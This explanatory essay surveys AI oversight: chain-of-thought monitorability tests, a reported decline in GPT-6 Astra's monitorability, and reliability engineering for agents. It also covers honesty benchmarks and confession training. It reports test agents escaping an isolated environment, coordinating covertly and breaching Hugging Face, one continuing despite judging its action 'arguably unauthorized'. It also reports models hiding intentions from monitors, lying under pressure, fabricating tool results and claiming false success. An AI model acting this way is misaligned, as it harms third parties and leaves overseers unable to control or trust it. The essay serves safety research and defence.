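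The monitor in the false-alarm example would score 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.95 out of 1, even though more than 99% of its alerts were false. A high score therefore means that the evidence is there to find, but a company might still be unable to afford to review the alerts, because the score doesn't depend on how rare real cases are.

Intervention tests have another complication, because a model that receives a hint might have succeeded without it. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, corrects for this with a formula that *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also uses:

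score = min(F / R, 1)

F is the share of successful runs with the hint that the monitor attributes to the hint. R is the smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least half of the successes, so R is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30% of the successes to the hint, F is 0.3 and the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. But a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get the top score of 1, so this formula needs a separate check for false alarms.

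Outside researchers can now run many of these tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used them to compare Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a related model, and found similar monitorability even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset available, so the monitor had nothing to detect. This problem will recur because the better a model behaves in tests, the less the tests show about whether a monitor would notice bad behavior.

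### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

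*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's detailed report on the model as finding that Astra successfully controlled what it wrote 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because a model could be able to disguise its reasoning but have no tendency to do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the researchers asked the model to control and which monitorability test they used.

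Astra also did worse on direct measurements of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Full-context monitors, which OpenAI uses in practice, see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models. Apparently this improvement did not make up for the information its reasoning no longer revealed.

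OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence. Critics suspect that its looped architecture also contributed. The network repeats some of its internal processing before it writes the next token, so it can do more processing without writing anything down. OpenAI considers the architecture's effect on monitorability minimal so far. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for the trend in capability to explain. The experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

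A standard could help a great deal if design or training choices caused the decline, because companies could agree to avoid those choices. If greater capability alone can cause it, companies would have to limit capability or find another source of evidence.

Lower monitorability also makes apparent improvements in alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags came partly from a monitor reading the reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI warns that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

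### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' reasoning was quite revealing, but OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

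Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test would score them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

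OpenAI had several warnings, the earliest more than six weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of OpenAI's internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
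| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

By 19 July the attack had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ordinary logs were therefore enough to establish much of what had happened, but only after the attack had ended.

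OpenAI had monitors that could read reasoning. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The agents often described openly what they were doing. One noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still leaned towards continuing because it might help with the goal.

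OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how explicit the reasoning was, but the claim rests on the company's own retrospective test. OpenAI had also made its monitor better at detecting these behaviours after learning about them, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

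An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June a tool raised a correct alert and people traced it to the right test, but the test continued. Under a new rule, staff should pause anything they cannot clear within 30 minutes. This addresses the failure more directly than a better classifier would.

During the investigation, METR also found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Those logs were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Anyone monitoring AI on this scale will face the same difficulty, because people can check only a sample of the automated reviewers' conclusions.

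OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all internal tool use, and OpenAI runs a similar system when customers use the model with tools. It is also building software to shut down a whole class of tests at once, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

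### Accidents, early warning and the cost of watching

If AI is a normal technology, monitoring is mainly useful for catching accidents. A bank or a hospital needs to know when an agent has changed the wrong record or is about to send money to the wrong account. Most of these mistakes are visible in the agent's actions, so a monitor can catch them even if the model's reasoning is unreadable. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents, so companies have a commercial reason to use the results of monitoring research.

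Monitoring also produces evidence about how people use AI and where it goes wrong. If companies share the findings, records of what agents did would help with the adoption measurements and incident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

If superintelligence is coming, monitoring may provide early warning. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs for its research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. If someone had noticed this in May, OpenAI could have changed the training before running the tests. A company that uses AI to build its next model could look for similar trends.

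To give early warning, monitors only need to work on the systems that come before a superintelligence, but controlling the superintelligence itself would require much more. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI suggested that reading the chain of thought could be one of the few ways to oversee superhuman models. Astra makes this less plausible, at least with the current method.

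The main weakness is therefore that models may stop reasoning legibly. The method works only if a model needs to write down the important parts of its thinking and does not disguise them. Developers can themselves cause models to disguise their thinking. In the same 2025 work, OpenAI found that penalising models for expressing bad intentions left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught them to hide their intentions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since accidentally let automated graders see the reasoning in some training runs, which could create the same pressure to hide intentions.

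Developers can run the monitorability tests on each new model to catch a decline early. On the superintelligence view, those tests are probably the most valuable research in this area, because they show when a company should stop relying on the monitor. Classifiers that read activations might replace some of the lost evidence, though their value depends on progress in interpretability. On the normal-technology view, losing the reasoning would matter less, since a monitor could still watch an agent's actions and people could still limit what the agent can access.

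People who see AI as a normal technology give more weight to the harm that monitoring itself can do. If an agent handles someone's email, medical records or unpublished code, all of it ends up in the log, which a monitor needs to access. An employer could also use the log to watch its staff, and a thief who got it would have everything in one place. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to letting a chatbot read a user's search history applies here too. In the false-alarm example, about 1,000 of the 1,010 alerts concern people or agents that did nothing wrong, and someone who reviews them all may read a lot of private material for no benefit. Reviewing in stages cuts these intrusions to about 20, although software still reads the rest.

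The privacy risks of monitoring depend on where it takes place. Inside the company that builds a model, most of the activity is training and testing, so full records reveal little about the public. Early warning is also most valuable there. A hospital that wants to prevent accidents could often keep just a record of the AI's actions, for a short time, and give few people access to it.

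## Reliability engineering for AI agents

While monitoring catches failures as they happen, reliability engineering aims to make them rarer, more predictable and less damaging. Much of the work starts from the fact that an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If approval is correct, the agent's success rate is 60%. Another agent could have the same success rate by always handling the same 60% of requests correctly and always failing on the rest. The airline could send the requests the second agent fails on to its staff, but it would have to check every decision the first agent makes.

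### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is p^n. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

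Real errors are not independent, partly because agents can notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten mistakes in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm, and the agent's chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%.

Mistakes also cluster. An agent that misreads a request will build many later steps on the misreading, but it may make no mistakes on a request it understands. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong in one run out of ten and makes no mistakes in the other nine. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but about 90% of its runs succeed. Clustering can make failures harder to fix by retrying, though, because an agent that misreads a request once may well misread it again.

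The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk in long tasks, but it doesn't predict how reliable an agent will be. Researchers have to measure that by running whole tasks repeatedly.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues, including both Narayanan and Kapoor, did this for 15 models. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 metrics to measure them.

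| Dimension | Question | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time it attempts a task? | Variation in outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost or time |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy lost to tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them |
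| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the average, over all tasks, of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

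Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, while discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help anyone decide which results to check.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that caused the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99.

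Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

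Accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They were also uneven:

- Outcomes remained inconsistent, so agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Across runs they chose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
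- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, yet many were still sensitive to the wording of the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.
- The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The overall score depends more on accuracy than the paper suggests. It measures predictability with the Brier score, computed as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports its average success rate would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, although in both cases its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Higher accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score somewhat even if nothing else had improved, which makes the small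 gains more striking.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. Their evidence has limits. They used two benchmarks with one software setup for each, relied on another language model to judge safety violations, and did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out too late.

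### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time that a human expert would need. As METR explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

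chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. Setting the chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b). When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. When b is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. If agents instead failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the simple model of independent steps, the 80% horizon would be a little under a third of the 50% one.

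The 50% horizon has grown quickly. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks are also all software tasks, so the figures may not hold for other work.

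If an agent's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours under a constant failure rate and one hour under a logistic curve with b at 0.5. These figures are illustrations, not METR's measurements, but they show that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of what work an agent can do dependably. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for an agent that pays invoices unsupervised.

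A horizon also does not show whether an agent is consistent. At the 50% horizon, the agent might always complete half the tasks and always fail the others, or it might have an even chance on every one.

This distinction helps reconcile two findings that appear to conflict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues find little improvement in reliability. The METR paper addresses why agents now complete longer tasks, whereas Rabanser and colleagues study how variable and predictable an agent is at its current level of success. Agents can get much better at recovering from errors without getting much better at predicting their own failures.

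### Engineering around an unreliable agent

Engineers can also make a whole system safer without making the agent inside it more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on such measures in their case for keeping AI under control.

**Least privilege** gives an agent only the access that its current task needs. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the database, it could not have done so even if it ignored the instructions. Least privilege works only if the barriers that enforce it hold, and they failed before the Hugging Face attack.

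**Fail-safes** put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, a payment agent that loses its connection can leave the payment pending. Stopping isn't always safe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. A fail-safe that hands uncertain cases to a person also depends on good discrimination, meaning that the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. Suppose an agent gets 80% of cases right and hands over the 20% in which it is least confident. Every error goes to a person if discrimination is perfect, but with no discrimination the agent still gets 20% of the cases it keeps wrong.

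**Circuit breakers** stop or slow an agent when it crosses a threshold, such as a set number of refunds per hour. They limit the loss from a fault even when nobody understands its cause. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds an hour of up to $500 each, a fault that lasts three hours can cost no more than $30,000. The breaker has to run outside the agent's control, or a faulty agent could disable it.

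**Redundancy** means using several systems to do or check the same work. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote is right only 90% of the time. Independence is hard to get when the agents are copies of one model, and using different models may not be enough. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models' errors become more alike as they get larger and more capable.

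**Reversible actions** let people repair damage an agent has caused. An agent can move a file to a recoverable folder instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that a person can undo a whole group at once. But nobody can recall private data once an attacker has copied it, so irreversible actions need stricter permissions or approval in advance.

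**Formal verification** proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every permitted input. Nobody can yet do this for the general behaviour of a large language model, partly because nobody can write a complete specification of what a helpful assistant should do. Engineers can more realistically verify small, critical parts of the surrounding system, such as the program that checks permissions. They could also ask an agent to supply a proof with the code it writes. But a program proved to meet its specification can still do the wrong thing if the specification omits something important.

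### Ten principles for agents

The Singapore Consensus has a 2026 companion report on managing the risks of agents, which organises measures like these under ten principles.

| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | Access limited to the current task |
| Design | Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted and on whose authority |
| Design | Auditability | Records that let people reconstruct what happened |
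| Testing and release | Validated deployment | Tests and release rules suited to the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Testing and release | Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand and recover from attacks |
| Testing and release | Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that spread between agents |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Continued checks that the agent has not drifted from the version people approved |
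| Operation | Interruptibility | Ways to pause, stop and reverse actions that the agent cannot disable |
| Operation | Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can understand |
| Operation | Human oversight | Human decisions at chosen points, according to risk |

The companion report finds the strongest agreement, in both policy and practice, at the design stage. Least privilege is one of the clearest examples. Developers have better tools for principles that come from established security engineering. Testing and release has fewer settled practices, and the largest open problems include security among multiple agents and the safety of the outside tools that agents use. Legibility is well established as a legal and policy requirement, but a model's written reasoning, which is meant to provide it, does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

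Human oversight is already under strain because people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. The companion report's answer is to relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A company could then use the kind of measurements that Rabanser and colleagues propose, requiring a certain level of consistency before giving an agent more freedom.

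### What reliability work is worth on each view

If AI is a normal technology, the case for this work is strong. Unreliable agents cause accidents, and companies hesitate to use them where mistakes could do serious harm. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers could review the output before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a good assistant when someone reviews its work, but few hospitals or banks would let it act alone. Hospitals and banks would use better metrics, permissions and undo tools as soon as these existed.

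If AI becomes superintelligent, the same measures would be useful mainly before it does. AI companies increasingly rely on agents to write code, run experiments and check other models. An agent that misreports one experiment in 20 could mislead researchers about whether the next model is safe. Least privilege and circuit breakers don't depend on an agent's intentions, so they would also limit the damage from an agent with bad goals, as long as it couldn't get around them.

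This work could also do harm. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their scores without fixing the underlying failures, or treat a good score as sufficient grounds for release. A reliable agent can still consistently pursue something its users did not want. People who fear superintelligence also worry that, if greater reliability lets agents complete longer tasks, research that improves it could speed up the automation of AI research. Better permissions and undo tools carry less of this risk than training methods that make the agent more dependable. A separate question, which matters more for funding, is how much of this is ordinary product work that companies would do anyway.

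The hardest of the four questions is whether the methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Permissions and circuit breakers work only if the agent cannot find a way past them. Redundancy requires agents to fail independently, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated. Relaxing oversight of agents with good records assumes that they will behave as well without supervision as they did under it. The companion report does not cover agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether stronger models tend to fail at random or by pursuing the wrong goal.

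### Random errors and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure this by running the same model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but only the first model is consistently wrong in one direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

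They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers. For programming, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

The clearest result was that errors became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, errors were still more random in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same.

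Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions but equally random or more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

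Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If so, reliability engineering would be useful whether AI is a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. They also found that when they averaged the answers of E runs, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias didn't change, as theory predicts. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try it again.

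Critics criticized both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model whose error is almost entirely variance can still be unsafe. He also thinks the paper largely assumes away models that deliberately deceive people. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the effect of length reflects the questions more than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

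In the comments on RobertM's post, the paper's team conceded in one reply that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another reply defended the result on the grounds that a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome people did not want, so its failures would count as bias.

That defence works only if the deception shows up in the test. A model that answers correctly until it can gain something by misbehaving would have little error to divide. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers saw no serious flaw in the goals set by training. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. Their worry resembles Christiano's concern about models that learn to chase high scores.

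The Hugging Face attack looks more like this systematic kind of failure. More than half of the agents on the message board joined in, apparently with much the same aim, so a majority vote among them might well have approved it. This was one incident in which the agents influenced one another, so it does not show that stronger models usually fail this way. But the models were newer than those in the study, and they worked for long periods on tasks that many of them could not complete honestly.

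Even if most of a model's errors are random, systematic errors can dominate after redundancy reduces the random ones. Suppose 80% of a model's error is variance and 20% is squared bias. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance to 8% of the original error and leaves the bias at 20%. Total error falls by 72%, but about 70% of what remains is systematic, and adding more copies of the same model won't remove it.

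## Training models to be honest

People could find a model's systematic errors more easily if its reports of what it did were truthful. An agent's own report is often the main account of its work that anyone reads. Honesty training is meant to make these reports truthful, including about mistakes, unfinished work and broken rules.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and accurate if its beliefs are true. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932. A model that believes it opened in 1931 and says so is honest but inaccurate. If the model instead says 1932 because the user seems to want that answer, it is dishonest, even though the answer is right. A model that claims to be 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time is miscalibrated, but it may still be reporting its confidence honestly.

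Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A larger model can do better on such tests just by knowing more. MASK separates the two with about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to say something false about the claim.
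2. The researchers ask about the same claim three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. They count the answers as a belief only if they are consistent.
3. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the claim, and a program compares the results. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, it has lied. Comparing the belief with the truth gives its accuracy.

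*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six ways a prompt can pressure a model to be dishonest. It can push the model to deny a well-known fact, invent statistics, stand by an earlier falsehood, hide facts it received privately, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Many models also evaded the question, which MASK does not count as lying. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), which shows that a model can learn more facts without becoming more honest. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current systems.

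Models could often report afterwards that they had lied. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, its reply matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases.

In a few kinds of MASK prompt, the user requests text that would deceive someone else, so a high lie rate partly reflects obedience to a dishonest user. The benchmark covers explicit falsehoods but not omissions. It also infers a model's belief from its answers when it isn't under pressure to lie, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would be classed as honest but mistaken.

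### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Many of the false statements language models make aren't lies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' factual errors to both stages of training. A model that learns to imitate text will make mistakes even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model therefore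 scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. Answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

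Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 60% chance can expect to lose 0.6.

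The change can reverse which model looks better. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 50% chance on each of the other 40.

| Strategy | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 77 | 8 |
| Answer only the 60 | 57 | 48 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this scoring, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little effect while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets one model do well in different settings, since it can guess more freely when the penalty for a mistake is one point than when it is nine.

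The penalty works only if the model has some idea of how likely it is to be right. A model that is sure of everything will go on guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse, and proposes training models to state their confidence as well. The reward includes a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is

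p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time can expect a penalty of 0.24 if it says 60%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

Both methods require a grader who knows the right answer. If the grader can be fooled, p becomes the chance that the grader accepts the answer, and a model can raise p by being more convincing.

### False reports from agents

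*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model in Qwen-AgentWorld that simulates the results of an agent's actions. In training, the model learned to add assurances of success to those results, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the simulation more accurate.

The same paper cites a large analysis of real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, which found that inaccurate self-reports were a frequent and growing share of misalignment. That share could have grown partly because other faults became rarer. Even so, false reports are especially damaging in long projects, because developers and later agents use them to decide what to do next. If an agent wrongly claims a test has passed, the next agent may build on broken code.

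Some false reports can be prevented simply by having tools report their failures openly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool fails to return the value they need. Overall, they invented a value in 14.1% of cases under a prompt like those companies use in deployment, and in 10.2% under a neutral prompt. With the deployment prompt, the rate rose to 45.3% when the tool withheld a value for lack of permission but reported success. The rate was zero when the tool openly reported an error or a timeout.

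Among prompts taken from real software frameworks, the one that insisted most firmly on a final answer led to the most fabrications, much as a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Engineers can therefore prevent many fabrications by making tools report their failures and letting agents stop without an answer. This doesn't help when the agent itself took a shortcut that no tool recorded.

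### Rewarding a confession separately

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a training method for such cases, which they call confessions. It works as follows:

1. The model does its task and gives its main answer, which earns a reward in the usual way.
2. It then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions.
3. A grader rewards this report only for honesty. Admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

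Without the separation, a model that cheated would lose its reward by saying so. The separation also means that the grader doesn't have to be very good at catching lies. Suppose it accepts 90% of truthful admissions and catches only 20% of false denials. A model that cheated receives an average reward of 0.9 for admitting it and 0.8 for denying it, so training still favours admitting it. But if the grader accepted every admission and sometimes rejected truthful denials, a model that had done nothing wrong would get more reward by confessing.

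*Split Personality Training* (2026) credits the OpenAI method with low false-negative rates, meaning that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. The method helps people learn about misbehaviour but is not designed to stop it, so they still have to act on what they learn.

In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more willing to admit hidden aims in adversarial tests. This is encouraging because developers can easily check answers to simple questions but usually have no independent record of a model's aims.

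*Split Personality Training* raises the concern that honesty training could make a model worse at its ordinary work, because both methods change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that the model uses for that work. The paper instead trains an honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which are switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can neither improve nor harm the model's performance on that task.

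Simply asking a model for a second report may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a replication and extension of work by Huang and colleagues, prompted a model to write a structured record in the same output as its answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it was little use as an independent check. Unlike in OpenAI's method, the model was not trained to write honest records and did not write the record separately. Because the experiment changed both features at once, it can't show which matters more.

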